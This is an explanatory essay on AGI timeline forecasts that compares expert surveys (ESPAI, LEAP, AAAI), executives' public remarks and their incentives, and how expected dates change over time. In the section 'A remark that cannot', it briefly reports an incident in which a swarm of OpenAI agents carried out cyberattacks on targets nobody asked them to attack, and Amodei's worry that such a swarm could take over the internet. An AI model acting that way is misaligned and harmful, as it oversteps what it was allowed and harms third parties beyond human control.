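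The HLMI date may be the stranger of the two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar, since it means all tasks and not just intellectual ones. HLMI should therefore arrive well after AI can do most individual tasks. But in the same survey, researchers put HLMI only 24 years away, compared with 22 years for AI that could prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 17 years for AI that could wire a new house.

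The most likely explanation is that many respondents took HLMI as a loose name for human-level AI and gave the date they already had in mind, while the list of jobs in the FAOL question led them to consider the definition. If so, 2047 is a fair summary of when researchers expected something they would call human-level AI, but a poor estimate of when they expected machines to do every task.

Readers rarely see the later date, for FAOL. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. AI Impacts had acknowledged the problem two years earlier in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), where it described its HLMI headline as "biasedly not including" the answers about FAOL.

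### How much the analysis moves the date

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see which of AI Impacts' choices mattered. The choice of a gamma curve mattered very little. When he replaced it with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. The gamma curve did fit some individual answers badly, and by Adamczewski's informal count, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent put a 90% chance on a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This happens because the squared-error formula counts the gap between 90% and almost 100% as a small miss, even though it separates strong confidence from near-certainty.

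AI Impacts combines respondents' forecasts by taking the mean of their probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski uses the median. The mean is higher than the median for early years because a minority of respondents are very confident the milestone will come soon. It is lower for late years because some respondents think the milestone may never come. Using the median therefore produces a narrower forecast, with about the same 50% date but a much later 20% date and a much earlier 80% date.

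Other methods give extreme estimates more weight. If one person gives a 1% chance and another 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, while averaging the odds geometrically gives about 3.2%. If the first person instead says 0.1%, the ordinary mean only falls to about 5%, but the geometric method gives about 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method for the headline result because so many of the fitted probabilities were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single one of those would have determined the result regardless of the other estimates.

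The 50% date depends most on whether analysts treat high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as one question. Adamczewski thinks they are two wordings of the same question and gives them equal weight.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
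| Both together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the paper's, which is trivial compared with the other differences in the table. He is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

Merging the two forecasts stops people from quoting whichever date suits them. But if the two questions prompted people to imagine different things, 2073 is the midpoint of two separate forecasts and doesn't match either one. Adamczewski would prefer that nobody quote a single year. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103. That summary still hides a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of the experts gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

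### Who answers, and the 2024 wave

Since 85% of the people invited did not answer, the sample could still be skewed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, because researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more willing to answer.

AI Impacts looked for such a skew and reports in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate. They make up only around a tenth of the field, so the effect on the totals is small. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

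AI safety researchers are probably over-represented too. AI Impacts reports that only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly caps safety researchers' share of the sample. It also found that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction, 5%, as the whole group. That comparison covered only risk, so it doesn't rule out an effect on the forecast dates. But a group of that size could not shift the headline forecast to 2047 if the typical view were 2070. The survey's questions are a much larger source of error than its sample.

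AI Impacts has since released the 2024 wave, which 1,580 researchers answered. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates moved earlier. It gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so whether the gap between them has narrowed is unclear from it. The survey answers are also about two years old.

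### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. According to its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP aims to track numerically what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. Unlike ESPAI, which takes a fresh sample each time, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can tell whether individuals have changed their minds.

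LEAP's experts are also a broader group than ESPAI's. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The economists and policy researchers know less than ESPAI's respondents about how AI systems work, but probably more about how slowly workplaces change. Superforecasters have the best general forecasting record, but Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that they underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did.

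The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes AGI more briefly, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires greater skill but is less strict about how many tasks the system must cover.

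The panelists forecast AGI indirectly. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming this happens, they gave the year they expected it. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, but their median year was 2047.

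These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, though people often quote them as ordinary median dates. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for that chance and gives the experts' overall probability of an agreed AGI as 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Interpolating linearly between the conditional probabilities of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 puts that point in 2057 or 2058. The same method gives about a one-in-three chance by 2046, twenty years after the survey.

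This conversion treats the group's medians as one person's answers, but they may come from different people. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give a 95% chance of agreement before 2100 and a median year of 2070, another 80% and 2035, and the third 40% and 2050. The group medians are again 80% and 2050. But the overall chance reaches 50% in the early 2070s for the first member, around 2040 for the second, and not before 2100 for the third, so the median is in the early 2070s. The institute could find the true figure by converting each panelist's answers separately and then taking the median.

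LEAP's demanding definition of AGI accounts for much of the difference between its forecasts and the Valley's shorter timelines. In the same wave, panelists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The experts therefore expect about two decades between AI that reliably does a day's programming and AI that the panel will call AGI. Many people in the Bay Area expect a much shorter gap, because they think AI that can program will speed up the research needed for everything else.

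#### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One of LEAP's most quoted results is from a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant. According to the institute's summary, quoted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. One reader compared this with the full report and objected that the result had probably been "quite significantly misreported".

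A panelist who answers 23% to a question like this might mean that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. If the question is about how the panel will later vote, they might instead mean that they expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match.

Anyone who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario must also think that a randomly picked panelist has a 23% chance of choosing it. The expected share also equals the probability of the scenario if the evidence in 2030 is so clear that everyone votes the same way. But if panelists still disagree, the two numbers can differ. Someone certain that the vote will split 23 to 77, for example, would put the chance of a majority for "rapid" at zero. Anyone summarizing the results should therefore specify which number the panelists gave.

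The AGI question avoids this confusion because it specifies a majority and asks for the probability of getting one. It still measures when a panel will agree, which could be well after the system exists. Because the definition covers every non-physical occupation, a cautious panelist would not vote yes until someone had tested the system on a very wide range of jobs.

### A survey about methods that people read as a timeline

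In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in a report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. People often cite the survey in arguments about AGI dates, although it had no question about them.

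Researchers' doubts about current approaches don't show that they think AGI is far off, although sceptics cite those doubts as proof. A researcher could believe that current approaches will fall short but expect someone to find the missing idea within five years, while another could think they will succeed only after thirty years of building power stations and chip factories. The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous. If a laboratory adds a new training method to a larger model, one respondent could classify that as scaling up and another as a change of approach.

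One common argument for short timelines is that AGI will arrive soon because companies only need more computing power. Most of AAAI's respondents rejected that premise.

### Different questions or different people?

The Valley polls and the large surveys differ in both their questions and their respondents. The table compares the main ones.

| Question | What has to happen | Who answered | Middle answer |
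|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Machines could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | 59 people who work on extreme risks | 2033 |
| Cerebral Valley, 2025 | A committee declares AGI under the Microsoft-OpenAI agreement | Mostly founders and investors | 2030 (most common answer, not the median) |
| ESPAI's HLMI, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 1,714 published AI researchers | 2047 |
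| ESPAI's FAOL, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 774 published AI researchers | 2116 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts | 2050 if it happens before 2100; about 2057 overall |

Cerebral Valley's question is too unusual to compare with the rest, but the summit's can be compared with ESPAI's fixed-probability version, since both ask for the year when the chance reaches 50%. In that version, the researchers' HLMI date was about 2040, not 2047. Using that date cuts the gap between the summit and the researchers from 14 years to 7. The summit's attendees also answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress, and their definition allowed nearly 10% of roles to remain beyond AI's abilities. Those two differences could plausibly account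 for the other 7 years. If so, the safety community's dates would look quite ordinary for people who follow AI.

The comparison with FAOL leads to the opposite conclusion. The summit's definition is worded almost the same way as FAOL. Both are met when machines could perform whole roles, not just tasks, better and more cheaply than people, even if no one has adopted them. But the median researcher who named a year for FAOL gave 2093, sixty years after the summit's median. The main difference between the definitions is that FAOL also includes the last 10% of roles. Either researchers think those roles will take several decades longer than the rest, or the two groups have very different expectations.

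Changing the question has shifted forecasts more than changing the group that answers it. In ESPAI, researchers educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere differed by 11 years on HLMI. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed by 3 years on AGI. On the eight-hour software tasks, the public's median was 2037, 9 years later than the superforecasters'. Changing the question moved the dates given by randomly chosen researchers by 17 years in one case and 69 in another. On that evidence, wording could easily account for the whole gap between the summit and HLMI.

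The summit attendees and the LEAP panel both answered in 2026, so neither group had seen much more progress than the other. Several attendees said that physical work had pushed their dates back. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, but its overall date is 2057, about 24 years later than the summit's. Some of that gap must come from LEAP's stricter standard and from the wait for a majority to agree. However, an attendee who expects machines to be capable of 90% of all roles by 2033 is unlikely to think they won't be able to do the remaining office jobs until 2057. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects who answered, including the tendency of people with short timelines to go into AI safety.

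Wording doesn't explain a fixed share of the gap, because the same change of wording affects some people's forecasts more than others'. The choice of definition hardly changes the date given by someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, since they see little time between automating 90% of jobs and automating all of them, but someone who expects each profession to present its own obstacles may put the two fifty years apart. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of who was asked, AI Impacts or the Forecasting Research Institute could ask a random part of its own sample the summit's exact question, and the summit's organisers could ask LEAP's question of theirs.

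## What company leaders and investors say in public

Company leaders and investors who talk about AGI in public choose their own milestones and wording, whereas survey respondents all answer the same question. They often speak while raising money or launching a product. Their remarks are still the best-known evidence for short timelines. Because the speakers are named, we can also compare their remarks with what they say later, which anonymous polls don't allow.

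### How a remark becomes a data point

Comparing remarks fairly requires recording who spoke, when, exactly what they expected to arrive, how likely they thought it was, and where the remark first appeared. A mistake in any of these details can change the estimated time until arrival by years.

The date of a prediction is easy to get wrong because articles repeat old remarks. In late 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of that year. Musk had said so in late 2024, about a year before that deadline. A reader who took the remark as new would have thought he expected such AI within weeks.

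A more serious mistake is to confuse the predicted milestone with a later one. In Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview from early 2026, Dario Amodei recalled predicting that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code. Many people thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. Amodei sees several steps between the two. In his view, AI first writes every line, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and setting up systems, and then does all of it. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that.

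The same confusion can make a forecast seem to slip later. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within two or three years AI might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In 2026 he gave one to three years for something far more capable. If both answers are recorded as "years to AGI", his date seems to keep getting later, as some critics have concluded. The critics have a point, since Patel's 2023 question was about roughly human-level AI, and Patel had assumed that a system that could pass the conversation test would automate much of white-collar work. But the threshold Amodei himself named in 2023 was lower than the one he used later.

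An interview's title is a poor substitute for what the speaker said. A reading list from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* includes Patel's interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, titled "AGI is still 30 years away". Someone recording a forecast from that title would put down 2055, but Erdil's own median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

### A remark that can be converted

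In a 2026 interview, Amodei gave probabilities for two time horizons, which makes his forecast unusually easy to quantify. He put a 90% chance on having a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, meaning AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as an office worker does. He assigned half of the remaining 10% to disasters, such as a war in Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half to the possibility that AI masters work with checkable answers, such as coding, but not work like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a "50/50" hunch that it would take one to three years.

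If three years is Amodei's median and ten years his 90th percentile, the lognormal curve used earlier for "2 to 20 years" gives a 10th percentile of 3² ÷ 10, or 0.9 years. His 80% interval therefore runs from about one year to ten, half as long at each end as that range. The curve gives a one-in-three chance of success within two years and a 29% chance that it takes more than five. Even Amodei, whose timelines are among the shortest of any leader's, seems to have thought it more likely than not that success would take more than two years.

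The result is approximate. His median would be slightly under three years if he also saw some chance of success in the first year. Later in the interview he raised his ten-year figure to 95% or even 99%. Using 99% lowers the 90th percentile from ten years to about six, a big difference to someone deciding how long their savings must last.

He sounded more certain in Davos in early 2025, where, according to Gizmodo, he told an audience that "we will have" AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In the interview, he called those dates a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. He may have lost confidence since then, but it seems more likely that he spoke more loosely onstage.

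### A remark that cannot

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet".

The remark's speaker, date and source are clear. Its milestone is a dangerous ability, not AGI, so it doesn't belong in a table of AGI dates. Even in a table of dangerous abilities, it would have no median, because "could" doesn't give a probability. The table below shows the medians implied by different readings of "could", assuming a lognormal distribution as wide as the one for "2 to 20 years" (sigma of 0.90).

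| Chance within one year | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 8 years |
| 10% | about 3 years |
| 50% | 1 year |

Amodei's sentence about the attack gives no probability, so the correct entry is "possible within 6 to 12 months, probability not stated". That is still useful, since a 10% chance of such an attack would justify a good deal of preparation, but listing it alongside other people's medians would be a mistake. Phrases like "as early as 2027" and "may be only" also leave the probability unstated. Amodei (2026) uses the second in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that AI may be only one to two years from building its own successor without human help.

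Some public remarks are specific enough to put a limit on the speaker's median timeline. Sam Altman told Bloomberg in early 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If "probably" means more than 50%, his median was at most four years away, but it could have been shorter by an unknown amount. His earlier phrase "thousands of days" is almost useless for estimating a median, since 2,000 days is five and a half years and 9,000 days is nearly 25.

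### What seven leaders have said

The table gives recent dated remarks by seven well-known figures. "Remaining time" counts from the date of the remark.

| Speaker | When | What has to arrive | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | About 50% within 3 years, at least 90% within 10 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early 2025 | AGI, undefined | "Probably" within 4 years |
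| Sam Altman | December 2026 | "The singularity" | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2 to 3 years |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | About 1 year |
| Elon Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | "100%" by 2030, about 5 years |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Late 2025 | AI that learns like a human and then surpasses humans | 5 to 20 years |
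| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | Late 2025 | AGI | About 10 years, from an episode title |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | January 2025 | AGI | "Years, if not decades" |

The heads of the largest AI laboratories gave AGI timelines of four years or less, while Sutskever and Karpathy, who have both left OpenAI, gave longer ones. In late 2025, Sutskever estimated 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045, but he attached no probability to the range, so it has no median. If he thought AGI in under 5 years was about as unlikely as AGI in more than 20, the lognormal curve would put his median at √(5 × 20), or 10 years, the same as Karpathy's estimate.

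Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about learning. Sutskever's milestone requires a system that learns as a person does. Patel pressed Amodei on this ability, using his own video editors as an example. An editor learns his tastes and his audience's over six months, whereas an AI model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips and then not improve with feedback. Amodei replied that such learning may not be necessary. Models acquire very broad knowledge in training, and they can take in a million words of new material at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought these might be enough for his country of geniuses, and that there was a good chance of solving on-the-job learning within a year or two anyway.

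Coding seems to support Amodei's view, because the code already records much of what a new engineer needs to learn. Patel doubts that many other jobs have such a complete record. If Patel is right, AI could reach Amodei's milestone on schedule in programming but years late in video editing.

The newest remarks are the hardest to convert into dated forecasts. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reported that Altman told a podcast released on December 6 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and understanding. The term has no agreed threshold and Altman gave no date, so it would be wrong to record his remark as a forecast that the singularity will arrive within a year. He also said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly.

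### Leaders who say AGI is already here

Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, told the London summit in June 2026 that we have probably reached AGI. According to Newcomer, he meant that people can give AI any problem and it can "basically exceed human capabilities".

Under this definition, a system only has to solve problems that a person selects and gives to it. It doesn't have to find the problems itself, learn a company's habits or hold a job for a year. Gomez also said that AI had left everything in large companies except coding "essentially untouched". So by his definition, AGI can exist while most offices work much as they did before.

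A few months earlier, Amodei had told Patel that we were not "basically at AGI", because everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed. He was judging by visible consequences, while Gomez was judging by ability on a given problem. This difference probably explains more of their disagreement than the improvement in models between the two remarks.

If someone says AGI has already arrived, their forecast is zero years, but only by their own definition of AGI. Combining such zeros with forecasts of harder milestones distorts the median. If four leaders say 3, 4, 10 and 20 years, the median is 7. Adding a fifth who says AGI is already here lowers it to 4, even though nobody has changed their mind about how fast AI is improving.

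Gomez's claim that AGI is here matters less for planning than it sounds. A lawyer who hears it in 2026 and still has a full workload can conclude that this kind of AGI does not immediately replace lawyers, but still doesn't know when a system that could replace them will arrive.

### An investor's two-word forecast

The clearest investor forecast of a short timeline is also the hardest to check, because it neither defines AGI nor gives a probability. Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report published nine predictions on October 8, 2026. The last one in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Subtracting the years gives a timeline of one year, but a date in 2027 could be anywhere from under three months to almost fifteen months after the prediction. The predictions are due to be graded in 2027, possibly before the year is over.

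Most of the other predictions name an observable event, such as a state law requiring businesses to accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. The previous year's report had predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on advertising by AI agents would reach $5 billion. The report graded this a miss because neither number was reached. Lee argues that because the prediction set thresholds, the miss showed that agents were shopping but not yet on a large scale. The AGI prediction does not define AGI, so no result in 2027 could be informative in this way.

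Benaich has reasons for expecting rapid progress. According to the report's figures, which Lee cites, the combined annualised sales of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Claude, Anthropic's AI, led under 1% of the company's model research and development work in February and 26% in August. These figures are good evidence that AI is improving and spreading fast, but they can't show that it will reach AGI in 2027 unless Benaich specifies what AGI would have to do.

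Lee defends the missing definition by arguing that the prediction may be more a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and that choosing a definition would largely decide the answer in advance. Both arguments are reasonable, but they imply that "AGI 2027" expresses a mood. Benaich's confidence is also unclear. By the report's own grading, 33 of the 69 predictions assessed since 2018 earned full marks, so inclusion doesn't imply near-certainty.

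### Do executives gain from short dates?

Critics argue that we should largely ignore what AI executives say about AGI, much as we would ignore a crypto executive's forecast for crypto. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can help AI executives raise money, hire people and get attention.

Founders seeking funding have a clear motive to predict short timelines. Newcomer reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a startup founded by former staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, raised $650 million on the bet that AI can learn to improve itself. Investors would have had less reason to invest if the founders had told them to expect results in 2060. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) writes that he has invested in AI companies since 2013, so he too gains when other people expect a great deal from AI.

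Ambitious talk also helps with hiring. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalled that OpenAI's early pitch to researchers was "just come build AGI". He said the idea was so heretical at the time that it put off 99% of people but attracted the most original thinkers. The pitch gave no date, but a goal that might be reached in five years is more attractive than one that might take fifty. The pitch also filled the company with people who already believed in AGI.

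Executives' forecasts may be biased even when they are sincere, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund the most confident founders. The executives who result from this selection can have shorter timelines than equally informed people who chose other work. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and portrays him as someone near the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Ojha may well be right about Amodei's motives, but that doesn't show whether Amodei's dates are right.

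One reply to the argument from incentives is that people with no AI company to promote also expect AGI fairly soon. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met, so they are unlikely to be promoting it. Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years and Bengio's of 2028 to 2043 support the view that AGI could come within two decades, but they give much less support to Hassabis's two to three years.

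Another reply is that some people with the same incentive give longer dates or resist the hype. Sutskever, who runs an AI company, said 5 to 20 years. LeCun was working for Meta when he said AGI might take decades. According to Gizmodo, Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called the excitement about AGI a kind of "hypnosis". At the London summit, R. Martin Chavez of the investment firm Sixth Street dismissed the idea that AI would replace white-collar work in any major way, and pointed out that Goldman Sachs employed far more people after 15 years of automation.

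LeCun and Benioff have commercial interests too. LeCun favours a different approach to AI from the one most laboratories use, so the failure of today's models would help his case. Benioff sells software for human employees to use. Companies raising money to build AGI with current methods therefore have the strongest incentive to give short dates, while the incentive is weaker or even reversed elsewhere in the industry.

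Some executives have also asked for limits on their own products. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would slow the most advanced work. These requests suggest that short timelines are more than a sales pitch. But warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules can burden smaller rivals more than large companies. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of both hype and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself).

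Executives also need accurate forecasts for their own use. Amodei told Patel that buying computing power on the assumption that growth would continue at its recent rate could bankrupt Anthropic if he was wrong by a single year. This gives him a strong reason to make a careful private estimate, but he doesn't have to share it, and making an optimistic remark in public carries far less financial risk than buying a data centre.

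The incentive argument is about how much a remark should change our minds, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose you give AGI within five years a 30% chance, and you think an executive would publicly predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it were not. Hearing the prediction multiplies your odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and raises your estimate from 30% to 39%. If the figures for a disinterested expert were 70% and 20%, the same prediction would multiply your odds by 3.5 and raise your estimate to 60%.

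On these numbers, an executive's short date is weak evidence. A long date from the same executive would be much stronger evidence, because it would multiply the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or a quarter, and cut your estimate to about 10%. That is a good reason to give more weight to Sutskever's range than to another short date from a laboratory head, at least if Sutskever's company gains from short dates as much as its rivals do.

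### Why lists of quotations sound so bold

Most people see these forecasts in lists, which make the industry sound more confident than it is. The Gizmodo article, a typical example, opens with forecasts from Amodei, Musk and Altman, adds Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight", then contrasts them with more cautious experts. It also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, though AI could do most people's jobs without surpassing everyone at everything.

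Public remarks can overrepresent short timelines because journalists looking for a striking forecast have little use for "I don't know", and people with short timelines tend to repeat them more often. For example, if three of ten executives expect AGI within three years and say so every month, while the other seven expect it later and say so once a year, a year of their remarks would contain 36 short forecasts and 7 longer ones. About 84% of the forecasts would come from 30% of the executives.

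Writers then shorten what they quote. "One to three years" is the most newsworthy part of Amodei's interview, and the ten-year figure is easy to leave out. When a person gives a broad range, lists of predictions often include only the earliest year.

Even a careful table of predicted dates can leave out sceptics, because many of them never name a year. Gizmodo quotes two dissenting executives, Benioff and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". Neither remark includes a date, and nor does LeCun's "years, if not decades". Averaging the listed dates therefore leaves out the people most likely to have given late ones. A fairer list would count each person once, keep the full range when someone gives one, and show how many people declined to name a year.

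## Whether the expected dates have moved

To tell whether opinion has moved, we have to compare forecasts made at different times. The change in remaining time equals the change in the expected date minus the years between the forecasts. Someone who keeps predicting the same date therefore expects a shorter wait each year without having changed their mind, while someone who always says AGI is 20 years away is moving their expected date back by a year every year.

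AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers show how much this matters. Grace and colleagues report the years in the table, which are when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines doing every task) and full automation of labor (FAOL, machines able to do every occupation).

| Survey | HLMI date | Remaining time | FAOL date | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
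| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected time remaining until HLMI fell by 14 years. One year had passed, so the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the remaining time fell by seven years, but six years had passed, so the date moved only one year earlier. The 2022 forecast date for FAOL was 28 years later than the 2016 one.

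The announcement of the December 2024 survey suggested earlier dates but gave no new year for HLMI, so the table can't be extended. If researchers in 2024 still expected HLMI in 2047, it would have been 23 years away, but only an expected date before 2047 would be a further move towards short timelines.

### Why AGI can stay five years away

A person's beliefs about when AGI will arrive can be consistent even if their expected wait never shrinks. Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest part of their range, which moves the median of the rest to a later date.

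The person in the earlier example has 10th and 90th percentiles of 2 and 20 years on a lognormal curve. After two years without AGI, they can rule out the dates to which they gave a 10% chance. Their new median splits the remaining 90% in half, so it falls at the old 55th percentile, about 7.1 years from the original forecast. The same calculation works for longer waits.

| Years passed without AGI | Median, counted from the start | Remaining time |
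|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 7.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 5 | 10.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 10 | 15.9 years | 5.9 years |

This person could say "five or six years" for a decade without contradicting themselves. The calculation assumes that they learn nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived. But they would also see what AI could do, and surprisingly fast progress should make their expected date earlier. Someone who has kept the same date for years has therefore usually seen enough progress to cancel out the drift toward later dates.

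### The same people, asked twice

The strongest evidence that people have changed their minds comes from asking the same people the same question twice, because a difference in their answers cannot be due to the wording or to who was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with LEAP, its standing panel. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists gave probabilities for how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture.

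Expectations rose modestly among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' mean went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's mean barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Many individual answers changed more than these averages suggest, with 15% of participants going up by more than a full level and 11% going down by as much. Some of those people must have had real reasons, but others probably just gave a different answer to a hard question nine months later.

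The question was about impact, so the answers don't show whether any panelist's expected AGI date changed. A panelist could raise their answer because they now expect AGI in 2038 instead of 2045, or because they think AI like today's will spread faster through ordinary businesses. The institute asked for AGI dates in the 2026 round, and asking the same panelists again would be the best available test of whether their dates are moving.

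An older pair of forecasts was about AGI itself. In late 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. A few months later, a very similar set of members gave slightly higher figures (Samotsvety, 2023). The group warned that members who find AI important may have been keener to take part. This selection effect could make both sets of figures too high, but it would explain the rise only if it had grown stronger between the two forecasts.

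### The same question, asked of new people

Each AI Impacts survey draws a new sample, so results could change because different people answered. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey and covered six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest, and that the change in the HLMI date was far too large to be due to chance. The change in sample therefore probably explains little of the 13-year change in the date.

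The survey's narrower questions raise a more serious doubt. For 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. If researchers thought AI in general had advanced sharply, it seems odd that they would expect HLMI 13 years sooner but these tasks only one year sooner.

The two results are more consistent when measured as proportional changes in the remaining wait. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 37%, and the wait for FAOL by 35%. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027, but the wait fell from seven years to four, or by 43%. Researchers expected most of the specific tasks within ten years. If a task was seven years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, its remaining wait would have fallen by about a third over the 15 months between the surveys.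 Researchers seem to have shortened every wait by roughly a third, which moves the dates of distant milestones more than those of near ones.

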